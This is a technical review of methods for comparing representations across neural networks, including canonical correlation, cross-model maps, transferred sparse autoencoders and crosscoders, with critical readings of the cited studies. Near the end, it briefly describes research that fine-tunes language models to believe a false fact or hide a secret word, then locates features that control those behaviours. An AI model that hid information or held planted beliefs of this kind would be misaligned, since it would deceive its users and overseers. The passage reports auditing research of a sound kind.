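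## Separating shared from model-specific directions

Two separately trained models have no common residual stream, so the identity can't serve as a baseline for the map between them. The map's gain along a direction doesn't show whether the models share that direction, because the gain also depends on how much each model's activations vary. Finding the shared directions requires rescaling both models' activations to remove these differences in variance, then testing on new text which parts of the target's activations can be predicted from the source's.

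### Removing the scales

Whitening rescales an activation so that its variance is one in every direction. In the example with *s*, *u* and *v*, the whitened source is (*s*, *u*) and the whitened target is (*s*, 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*). The gains of the least-squares map between them are the canonical correlations, 1 for *s* and 0.6 for *u*. Before whitening, *u* had the larger gain.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that doesn't involve a map. The first canonical correlation is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the source's entries and a weighted sum of the target's. Each later pair of sums is chosen the same way, except that each sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network.

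If *P* = *U*Λ*V*ᵀ is the SVD of the whitened map, the weights for the *i*-th pair are *S*^−½*v*ᵢ in the source and *T*^−½*u*ᵢ in the target. Projecting activations onto these weights gives the pair's scores. The pattern of source activity that accompanies a high score is *S*^½*v*ᵢ, which can point in a quite different direction, so the source weights shouldn't be used as a steering vector.

Stretching either network's activations leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because whitening undoes the stretch. This helps when comparing models that may store the same features at different scales. It also means a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the direction with the most variance.

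Weighted sums of entries can reveal agreement between two networks that no pair of individual entries shows. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes two groups of sensors that share a weak signal, hidden in each sensor by noise and interference. The same can happen with neurons. Suppose one network has the entries *n* and *n* + 0.1*s*, and another has *m* and *m* + 0.1*s*, where *n*, *m* and *s* are unrelated features with a variance of one. The second entries of the two networks have a correlation of about 0.01, but subtracting the first entry from the second gives 0.1*s* in both networks, a correlation of 1. This shared direction accounts for about 0.25% of each network's variance, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variance would miss it.

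### Correlations that arise by chance

Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted sums of each network's activations that correlate most strongly, so it also finds correlations that are due to chance. When both networks have more dimensions than there are pairs of activations, every canonical correlation on the fitting data equals one, even if the networks have nothing in common.

Adding pairs reduces this problem slowly. For two unrelated Gaussian activations with *d* entries each and *n* pairs, where *n* is more than 2*d*, random matrix theory puts the largest squared canonical correlation near

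4(*d*/*n*)(1 − *d*/*n*)

With 768 dimensions and 4,000 pairs, this is 0.62, so the largest correlation would be about 0.79 with nothing shared at all.

One common remedy, SVCCA, keeps only the highest-variance directions of each network before computing the correlations, as *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* explains. This leaves fewer dimensions in which to find accidental agreement, but it also discards low-variance shared directions like 0.1*s*. Choosing the weights on one set of texts and measuring the correlations on another doesn't require assuming that shared directions have high variance.

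### Are the shared directions the useful ones?

In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) tested whether agreement between models identifies useful directions better than variance does. They used image models of four sizes, with 192 to 1,024 dimensions. For each pair of models, they whitened both sets of activations and computed as many canonical directions as the smaller model has dimensions. They then trained a linear classifier on these directions to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs.

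For a 768-dimensional model paired with a 384-dimensional one, the classifier reached 73.1% accuracy with 384 canonical directions, 68.4% with the 384 directions of highest variance, and 68.6% with all 768 original entries. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is a better criterion than variance for choosing directions.

Much of this gain probably comes from whitening. When a model keeps as many canonical directions as it has dimensions, the procedure is only an invertible change of coordinates, which can't give a linear classifier any new information. Yet the smallest model's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7% or 44.8% with each of its three partners, probably because the classifier, which trained for a fixed 100 rounds, learned faster from whitened inputs.

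A fairer baseline for the 768-dimensional model is therefore 74.7%, its accuracy after the same procedure with all 768 directions. With only the 384 directions it shares with the smaller model, its accuracy is within 1.6 points of this, so those directions hold most of the information about object classes. But the experiment doesn't show that choosing directions by agreement between models is better than choosing them by variance, because the high-variance directions apparently weren't whitened. Even so, 192 high-variance directions did better than 192 canonical directions for the largest model, with 78.1% accuracy compared to 76.3%.

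### Scoring each target direction

A canonical correlation doesn't say how much of the target's activity is at stake. Reduced-rank regression adds this, because it ranks target directions by the variance of their predictions. The example shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | *s* | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the least-squares map | 0.167 | 2.4 |
| Canonical correlation | 1 | 0.6 |
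| Target variance predicted | 0.25 | 5.76 |
| Share of that target coordinate's variance | 100% | 36% |

The two methods differ only in how they weigh errors. Reduced-rank regression uses an error's absolute size, while canonical correlation uses its size relative to how much the target varies in that direction. Whitening the target first makes the predicted variances equal to the squared canonical correlations, 1 and 0.36, so a rank-one map keeps *s* instead of *u*.

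The most direct way to find out what the source predicts is to score each target direction on text that played no part in the fit. For a target direction *w* and fitting error *e*, the share of variance predicted is

*R*²(*w*) = 1 − (average of (*w*·*e*)²) / (variance of *w*·*y*)

The last row of the table gives this share for each target coordinate in the example. A score of zero means the map does no better than always predicting the mean. Scores can be negative if the map is overfitted, or if it is a rotation and can't shrink its predictions. A single score for the whole target would hide the differences between coordinates. In the example, the least-squares map predicts one coordinate perfectly but only 37% of the total target variance.

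The coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, so it makes more sense to score the target's principal directions, or canonical directions chosen on the fitting text. Some of these directions must score badly when the target is wider than the source. The output of a linear map from the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller Gemma 2 model to the 3,584 of the larger one can vary along at most 2,304 independent directions. At least 1,280 canonical directions of the larger model therefore have a correlation of zero, regardless of what the two models have learned.

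### Why a direction may be hard to predict

A low score may mean that the direction is model-specific, like *v* in the example. But it can also have other causes.

Noise can make it hard to tell shared directions from model-specific ones. A language model normally produces the same activation each time it processes the same text, so its activations don't have the measurement noise found in brain recordings. They can still vary in ways that depend on chance differences in training and that the model never uses. The fitted map is also noisy when there are too few pairs of activations.

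The content may also be shared in a nonlinear form. Suppose a source coordinate holds *s*, which is distributed symmetrically around zero, and a target coordinate holds *s*² − 1. The source determines the target coordinate exactly, but the correlation between the two coordinates is zero, so the best linear map from *s* predicts none of the target's variation.

Different tests can tell these cases apart:

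- **More pairs.** If the score rises as the fitting data grow, the map was badly estimated.
- **A second copy of the target.** If a copy trained from a different random start can't predict the direction either, the direction probably reflects an accident of one training run.
- **A nonlinear map.** If this predicts the direction well, the source holds the necessary information. But a flexible map may also compute something that the source never computes for itself, such as the product of two features.

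A high score can also be misleading. If *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.5, the score for the second target coordinate rises from 0.36 to 0.68, even though the source still lacks *v*.

### Models that share no language

Zhou and colleagues examined the error of a fitted map in unusual detail. Their main experiments use the Goldfish models, small language models each trained on about a gigabyte of text in one of nine languages. The models have the same design, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, but share no vocabulary or training text. In a sample of the non-English training text, at most 0.1% of lines were in English, so accidental exposure to English is unlikely to explain the similarities.

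Zhou and colleagues first compared the models on translations of the same sentences. At the last layer, the average CKA score was 0.78 for correctly paired sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. The scores rose with the amount of training text and were higher for languages with similar syntax. Five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups gave similar averages of 0.71 and 0.18.

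They then fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages: a rotation, an affine map with a ridge penalty, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They tested each map on about 1,000 other pairs by mapping a sentence's activation and finding the target sentence at the smallest angle to it. The match was correct if that sentence was the translation. These are the averages at the last layer:

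| Map | Correct match among test sentences | Correct match among all sentences | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

The rotation is best at finding translations, even though its squared error is more than 50% higher than the affine map's. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a rotation preserves angles, which the matching depends on. The affine map may also do worse because it shrinks every direction it predicts poorly. This lowers the squared error, but even a weakly predicted direction can help tell one sentence from another.

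The neural network did no better than the affine map on any of these measures, so these results show no sign of content that the models share only in a nonlinear form. This is weak evidence against such content, since 4,000 sentences are not many for a network with over a million weights.

### Where the fitting error lies

Zhou and colleagues studied the rotation's error for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They used layer 8, near the depth where the rotation was best at finding translations. The error's norm was 79–93% of the target's, so its squared norm was 62–86% of the target's squared norm.

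They took the SVD of the error to see whether a few bad directions were responsible. The error had an effective rank of 147 to 246, compared with 43 to 67 for the target, and it took 265 to 357 directions to account for 90% of its squared norm, so correcting the rotation in a few directions would not remove most of the error. Of the error, 88–93% lay outside the target's top 10 directions and 68–73% outside its top 50. They infer that the rotation is accurate in the directions where the target varies most, and that even a large error can be functionally irrelevant if it lies in directions the model doesn't use.

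The percentages would be high even if the error were spread evenly over all 768 directions, with 98.7% of it outside the top ten and 93.5% outside the top 50. The error is four to nine times as concentrated in the target's main directions as it would be if spread evenly.

Comparing the error with the target's own variance in the same directions is more informative. The error within the top ten directions is at most about 10% of the target's total squared norm. The top ten directions of a target with an effective rank of around 50 probably hold several times that share, so the rotation probably predicts them fairly well.

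Outside the main directions, the rotation's error overstates how much of the target the source lacks, because a rotation can't shrink its predictions. If the mapped source and the target each have a variance of one along some direction but are unrelated, the rotation's error along it has a variance of two, twice that of always predicting the mean. The affine map can shrink its predictions, and its squared error at the last layer was 36% lower than the rotation's.

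It is harder to show that low-variance directions are irrelevant, because a later layer can amplify a direction that hardly varies. In the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gain in a layer was at least a hundred times the smallest. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure which directions their models use. One could test this by adding only the part of the error outside the top 50 directions to the target's own activations and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. Repeating this with the part inside the top 50 would show which part does more damage.

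### Moving facts between models

Zhou and colleagues instead test whether mapped activations still work, using 30 countries and their capitals. They give the English model the prompt "The capital of France is" and record its activation at the last token of the country's name in every layer. They then give the German model the same kind of prompt about a different country. At that country's name, they replace the German model's activations with the rotated English ones in every layer from a chosen one to the last. The replacement succeeds if it makes the German model more likely to answer "Paris". They test all 870 ordered pairs of different countries, with German and four other target languages.

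| Replacement activation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target model's own, from a prompt about the other country | 76–98% |
| English, rotated | 66–85% |
| English, not rotated | below 50% |
| Random, with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |

The rotations had been fitted on averages over whole sentences, and Zhou and colleagues didn't adjust them for this task. The result is therefore good evidence that the map preserves information about the country despite the large fitting error, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers.

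The main problem is that the test counts any rise in the probability of the English model's answer as a success, however small. According to the abstract, the replacement flips the German model's prediction to that answer in most cases. The probability could also rise because the replacement erased the original country. Random activations control for this to some extent, but they don't resemble the activation of any country. Inserting a third country's activation would be a better control, since it would show how much of the rise is specific to the right country.

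Results for other kinds of facts also show that neither 50% nor the target model's own score is a reliable reference point. Between English and German, random activations succeeded 5.3% of the time for a country's continent and 64.3% for the composer of a work. For inventors, the rotated English activations succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the German model's own. Such a result should be unlikely if the German model's score were a true ceiling, although the comparison has only 56 pairs.

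Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each language using the same pairs they report results on, which probably raised the main scores a little. With the starting layer fixed at 2, the success rate for capitals in German was 79.7%, compared with 85% at the best layer.

They also tried the affine map but left it out of the main results. It made the capitals of both countries more likely, and often favoured the original one. They judged it by a stricter measure than the rotation, requiring the new capital to gain more than the original. They attribute the failure to the affine map making activations too large. This could happen because single words vary in ways that sentence averages don't, so an affine map fitted on averages, unlike a rotation, may greatly enlarge activations in directions that barely varied in the averages.

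The experiment shows that a map can carry one kind of fact despite a large fitting error. The error may still be why the fixed-layer success rate in German is 18 points below the German model's own rate.

### Dimensions that recur across vision models

A direction that two models share may be absent from a third. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that recur across 162 models, without fitting maps between them. They ran every model on the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they made a table of the similarity between its activations for each pair of images, then decomposed the table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every image a nonnegative number, which might be high for all the animals or for everything red.

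Every dimension has a value for each of the same images, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. The 50 dimensions of each model were matched one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its matches, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the images. Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions. Independent runs of the same model gave a typical ceiling of 0.84.

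Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near the bottom of the universality scale, so it is unlikely that network design or image statistics alone produce the recurring dimensions. However, universality measures agreement with a set of almost entirely trained models, so these scores don't show whether untrained networks agree with one another.

Universal dimensions were also easier to interpret. People looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension and tried to find a common theme. They found none for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as at least partly about the meaning of the objects. Architecture, model size and accuracy didn't reliably predict how universal a model's dimensions were.

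Model-specific dimensions contribute as much, on average, as shared ones to reproducing a model's table of similarities between images. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the table. This loss had almost no correlation with the dimension's universality (0.01 over all dimensions). The test did not measure effects on the models' outputs, so it does not show that the models use both kinds of dimension equally.

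The one-to-one matching can make a shared concept look model-specific. Suppose one model has a single dimension for animals, and another has separate dimensions for mammals and for other animals, with equally many images in each. The second model contains everything in the first model's animal dimension, but the best match has a squared cosine similarity of only 0.5, which is close to the highest score in the study. A linear map would combine the second model's two dimensions and predict the animal dimension perfectly. Low scores could also come from an unstable decomposition, so a dimension is only convincingly model-specific if it reappears when the decomposition is run again on the same model.

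### From language models to brain recordings

Brain recordings are an extreme case of a target that shares little with the source. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* uses reduced-rank regression to find which directions in five language models predict the recordings. These recordings, made with electrodes in the brain or fMRI, come from people listening to a podcast or stories or watching a film. For each number of directions *k*, the study measures how well the best *k* directions predict held-out recordings.

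A linear map using only 1–3% of a model's dimensions was enough to match the full map's accuracy. For the podcast, an average of 20 directions brought predictions within 1% of their best. The study needed hundreds when it instead chose directions by their variance in the language model. The low-rank maps often did better than the full map, presumably because most of the discarded directions only added noise.

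This need not conflict with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that a rotation probably predicts the main directions best, because they ranked directions by variance in the target, whereas the brain study ranks them by variance in the source. A map can easily predict the main directions of its target from minor directions of its source. In the example, the source varies most along *s*, but most of the predicted target variance comes from *u*.

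Many of the predictive directions were shared across people. The study chose directions using all but one participant, then fitted a new map from those directions to the left-out person's recordings. For the podcast and fMRI data, this took about as few directions as when that person's recordings were included in choosing them. Directions carried over less well between datasets. This seems to be partly because the texts differed, since the loss was larger where the language model's own main directions also carried over badly (correlation 0.58).

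For the podcast recordings, activations from the last layer of an untrained GPT-2 significantly predicted the signals at 90 electrodes, compared with 541 for the trained GPT-2. For fMRI, they significantly predicted the signals in about 284,000 small brain regions, compared with 317,000. These counts don't measure the accuracy of the predictions. Still, an untrained network gives each word its own activation and mixes in information from earlier words, which seems to be enough to predict part of the fMRI signal in most of the same regions. A significant prediction of an fMRI signal is therefore poor evidence that the brain shares a feature the model has learned.

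Some of the predictive directions can't reflect shared content in any simple sense. Speech loudness was easier to read from them than from the same number of high-variance directions, even though the language models received only a transcript. The directions presumably capture text features that tend to accompany louder speech. Predicting a brain response to loudness from such features is like predicting *v* from *u*.

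The small number of directions is also hard to interpret. According to the study, coarse recordings may contain only a few dozen directions' worth of signal, or the language models may lack much of what the brain represents. Using a language model as the target instead of the brain would help separate these explanations. If two models share hundreds of directions, but only about 20 remain detectable after adding as much noise to the target as a brain recording contains, then the low rank reflects the limits of the recordings more than the brain itself.

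## Which interpretable features survive the map

Canonical directions measure how much two networks share, but people can rarely name what they represent. Directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often represent recognisable features, such as chess or the last comma in a list, so moving an SAE from one model to another can show which of these features a map preserves.

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into thousands of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the few strengths that aren't zero:

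*f* = σ(*Ex* + *p*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *q*

Each row of *E* is a readout that detects one feature, and *D* holds the direction that each feature adds. The function σ sets small strengths to zero. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping the number of active features small.

### Carrying a whole SAE to another model

Chen and colleagues moved SAEs from smaller models to larger ones, using the two-way maps described earlier. Let *F*(*x*) = *Mx* + *b* map the smaller model's activations into the larger model, and let *G*(*y*) = *Ny* + *c* map the larger model's activations back. To apply the smaller model's SAE to an activation *y* from the larger model, map *y* down with *G*, run the SAE, and map the result up with *F*. Substituting one formula into the next gives

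*f* = σ(*ENy* + (*Ec* + *p*))

*ŷ* = *MDf* + (*Mq* + *b*)

This is another SAE, which works directly on the larger model. Its encoder is *EN*, its decoder is *MD*, and the brackets contain its two new biases. The reverse map changes how the SAE detects features, while the forward map changes what each feature adds to the activation.

Because everything passes through the smaller model's space, the new SAE can detect and rebuild activity along at most 2,304 of the larger Gemma 2 model's 3,584 dimensions, however many features the dictionary has.

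Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. For each pair, they fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model with the highest SVCCA correlation to it. In the table, "added loss" is the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
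| Loss, larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Loss, smaller model finished by larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Loss, larger model finished by smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Loss, larger model mapped down and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |
| Unexplained variance, original SAE | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Added loss, original SAE | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
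| Added loss, transferred SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits how well a stitched network can do. The GPT-2 result fits this: a network with the smaller model's early layers and the larger model's later layers has almost exactly the same loss as the smaller model alone. In the other two pairs, the stitched network does worse than either model alone, so the map must also lose something the smaller model has.

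The transferred SAEs leave 39–52% of the larger model's variance unexplained, about two to three and a half times as much as the originals leave in the smaller models. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit on dimensions. But the same limit applies when the larger model's activations are mapped down and back without an SAE, and this round trip adds only 0.15 to the loss for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2, compared with 2.16 and 0.96 for the transferred SAEs. A more likely cause is that the mapped-down activations differ from those the SAE was trained on, and small differences can switch features on or off. In Gemma, by contrast, the round trip adds 0.30 and the original SAE adds 0.50, which together nearly account for the 0.85 that the transferred SAE adds.

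A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for training a new one. For Pythia, starting from a transferred SAE took 30–50% less computation than starting from random values to explain around 90% of the larger model's variance, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. The decoder directions also turned less during training, which suggests that many started close to their final directions.

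The saving in computation depends on already having an SAE for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues estimate that fully training an SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for the smaller Pythia model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the larger one. Halving the second figure saves fewer operations than training the smaller model's SAE requires, so the method doesn't help someone who has neither SAE and needs only the larger model's. The advantage also shrinks as training continues, because the error falls faster with added computation when training starts from random weights.

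### Comparing what a feature does in both models

Reconstruction scores don't show which features transfer well, so Chen and colleagues computed an attribution score for each feature at every token by multiplying the feature's strength by its direct effect on the logit of the actual next token. They did this for the original feature in the smaller model and its transferred version in the larger one, then correlated the two scores over many tokens. A high attribution correlation means the feature is active in the same places in both models and favours the same next tokens.

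Each transferred feature comes from a known original, so the features don't need to be matched afterward. This avoids the main flaw in the dictionary comparison in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. But the score includes only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the larger model uses the feature, because the reverse map may predict it from something else that occurs in the same places.

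Most features transferred much better than they would have under a random map, but some did not transfer, and a few seemed to have the opposite effect after mapping.

### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues divided features into structural and semantic ones to see what distinguishes the features that transfer well. They had Gemma-2-9b-it rewrite sentences five times, keeping the grammar, punctuation and function words but changing the meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both sentences, while a feature for food is active only in the original. They classified features active in every version as structural and all others as semantic.

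In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The patterns in Pythia and Gemma were somewhat similar.

The difference in how well structural and semantic features survive may depend more on frequency than on meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that structural features are active more often. They therefore account for more variance, so fitting the map by squared error favors preserving them. Comparing structural and semantic features that are equally frequent would show whether meaning also matters.

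The classification is also noisy. Any feature for the word "But" counts as structural, because the rewrites keep that word. The rewriting model didn't always change the topic. All five rewrites of a sentence about a promo code still mention a discount or offer code, so a feature for special offers would count as structural. In another example, three of the five rewrites are about broccoli. The semantic group contains all the remaining features, including one for words ending in "-bility", which is about the form of words.

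Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific semantic features. The experiment can't show this, because every feature in it comes from the smaller model. Transferring an SAE from the larger model to the smaller one would be a more direct test.

The features tested include a few with known functions, such as entropy features, which mostly affect how confident a model is rather than which token it favours. They do this by writing large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits directly. Two such features in GPT-2 small kept both properties after transfer to GPT-2 medium.

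Another was an attention-deactivation feature, which makes an attention head attend to the first token, where the head typically has little effect. Chen and colleagues removed the feature's contribution to the head's input and measured how much attention to the first token fell. After transfer, they again found a head that the feature deactivated, but it also activated another. GPT-2 medium has more than 200 heads after the layer they used, so finding one with the expected response is weak evidence without a comparison to random directions. The share of the feature lying in directions that barely affect the logits also rose from 0.27 to 0.77, so the map didn't preserve the feature exactly.

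### Reusing the labels

Much of the work in interpreting a model goes into labelling its features. *Atlas-Alignment* tries to avoid repeating this work by mapping new models onto a single labelled SAE, which comes from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and has about 16,000 or 65,000 features. It runs the same passages through Gemma and the new model, and records the highest value each Gemma feature and each of the new model's neurons reaches in each passage. It then fits a matrix between the two sets of values, using 500,000 passages. This map connects one model's activations to another model's feature strengths, unlike the other maps described so far.

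A user can then choose a labelled concept and rank the new model's neurons by how well they match it. A search for chess found neurons in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that responded to chess commentary or chess software. The matches for dreams were looser. One neuron responded to a passage about dreams, another to a hallucination caused by tiredness, and a third to someone falling asleep.

These examples show that the labels can be useful for searching a model, but they do not show that the matched neurons represent exactly the same concepts. Keeping only the highest value in each passage discards information about which token produced it, so two features that tend to appear in the same passages, such as chess openings and the names of chess players, would be hard to tell apart.

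A map may not be necessary between a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that, for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, SAEs trained on the middle layer of one model worked almost as well on the other. They failed on activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total, and they didn't transfer at all for the first version of Gemma 2B.

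### Features that belong to the SAE

A feature may be missing from another model's SAE even though the model has it, because SAEs differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. So a 30% overlap between SAEs for two different models would not show that the models differ.

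Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features lie in subspaces that recur between runs, so they aren't simply noise. For example, two SAEs might both recover the same plane but divide it into different pairs of directions. Testing whether two models share a subspace is therefore safer than testing whether they share every individual feature. Kurochkin also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

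Transferring an SAE avoids this problem, since both models use the same dictionary. But a transferred SAE contains only features from the source, so it can't reveal features found only in the target. To find features that only one of the models has, researchers usually train a dictionary on both at once. Within a single model, *ReSAE* (2026) fits an affine map from an earlier layer to a later one, then trains an SAE only on the fitting error to find what is new at the later layer.

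### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models together. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one set of feature strengths. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from these strengths, so every feature has a direction *d*ᴬ in model A and a direction *d*ᴮ in model B. A common measure of how far a feature belongs to model A is

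‖*d*ᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that it is exclusive to A, and a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B.

A crosscoder can relate two models more flexibly than a linear map can. It has far more features than dimensions, so a single matrix need not map every feature's direction in one model to its partner in the other.

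The measure assumes that both models' activations have similar magnitudes. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects it for differences in width by dividing each norm by the square root of the number of dimensions. This correction isn't enough for models such as LLaMA and Gemma, whose variances per dimension differed by a factor of several hundred thousand in Sadeghi and Becker's measurements. Unless the activations are rescaled first, almost every shared feature would look exclusive to Gemma.

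### How a sparsity penalty creates false differences

Early crosscoders kept the number of active features small by adding an L1 penalty to the training loss. The penalty for each feature is its strength multiplied by the sum of its two decoder norms. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways this penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

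They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes an amount *a* to a model's activation whenever it is active, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount *w*. That model's part of the loss is then

(*a* − *w*)² + λ*w*

which is smallest at *w* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets reconstructed contributions of 2.5 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

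The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A single shared feature of strength *f* adds *f*(‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖) to the penalty. Two exclusive features of the same strength add *f*‖*d*ᴬ‖ + *f*‖*d*ᴮ‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They then divide this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects complete shrinkage, while repeating it on the reconstruction detects latent decoupling. The test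 uses the chat model's direction in the base model's space, so it works only for models that share coordinates.

In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features appeared to be exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no norm penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, in this case an average of 100 per token. Splitting a shared concept into two features therefore takes up two of these limited places instead of one. Most of the features that appeared exclusive to the chat model in this second crosscoder passed the test.

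Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive and split them into halves by exclusivity score. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same score failed to identify the influential features.

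The dictionary still misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding all the features closed 59% of the gap, but replacing only the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's closed slightly more of it. 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that structure a conversation, so some features that look like new concepts may be responses to the chat format.

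### When crosscoders miss real differences

Even with BatchTopK, training still favours shared features, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models and an exclusive one helps with only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the exclusive features that do appear tend to be active on many unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. One remedy is to reserve some features as shared, giving them the same direction in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty, so that the exclusive features can represent more specific things. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) recommends making this penalty 10–20% as strong as the one on exclusive features.

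The bias towards shared features is strongest when fine-tuning changes very little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models fine-tuned to have narrow behaviours, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Their crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, and has an extra loss for predicting how their activations differ. They also train it partly on responses written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning should be more visible. For each fine-tuned model, they examined the three features that looked most specific to fine-tuning and found some that could increase or suppress the trained behaviour.

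This is good evidence that the features are relevant to the behaviour, but not that the base model lacks them. Fine-tuning may make a model use a direction it already had. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models to test for this.

### Comparing unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. An exclusive feature can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders but generally produced more false positives.

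In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the features assigned only to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer questions about Tiananmen Square more truthfully. A feature assigned only to Llama made that model assert American superiority. Across five training runs that varied the random initialization and the share of exclusive features, the Qwen feature appeared in all five and the Llama feature in four.

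Researchers mostly choose the number of exclusive features in this design. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tried reserving 3, 5 or 10% of the dictionary for each model, and in some versions added a penalty for using exclusive features unnecessarily. Anthropic, in a description of Jiralerspong and Bricken's project, warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken say most of the ones they found don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

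To check whether a feature was really exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map between the models without using the crosscoder. They mapped the feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar their behaviour was from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is six minus this rating, so a 5 means the behaviour was least similar. Features from the divided dictionary scored 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder, and the political features all scored 5.

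A high score could also mean that the map was poor in that direction. Political topics are rare in general text, so fitting a map by squared error puts little weight on preserving features for them. Testing the map on equally rare features that both models are known to have would help distinguish these explanations. Even a correct score of 5 would show only that the other model has no linear counterpart of the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party.

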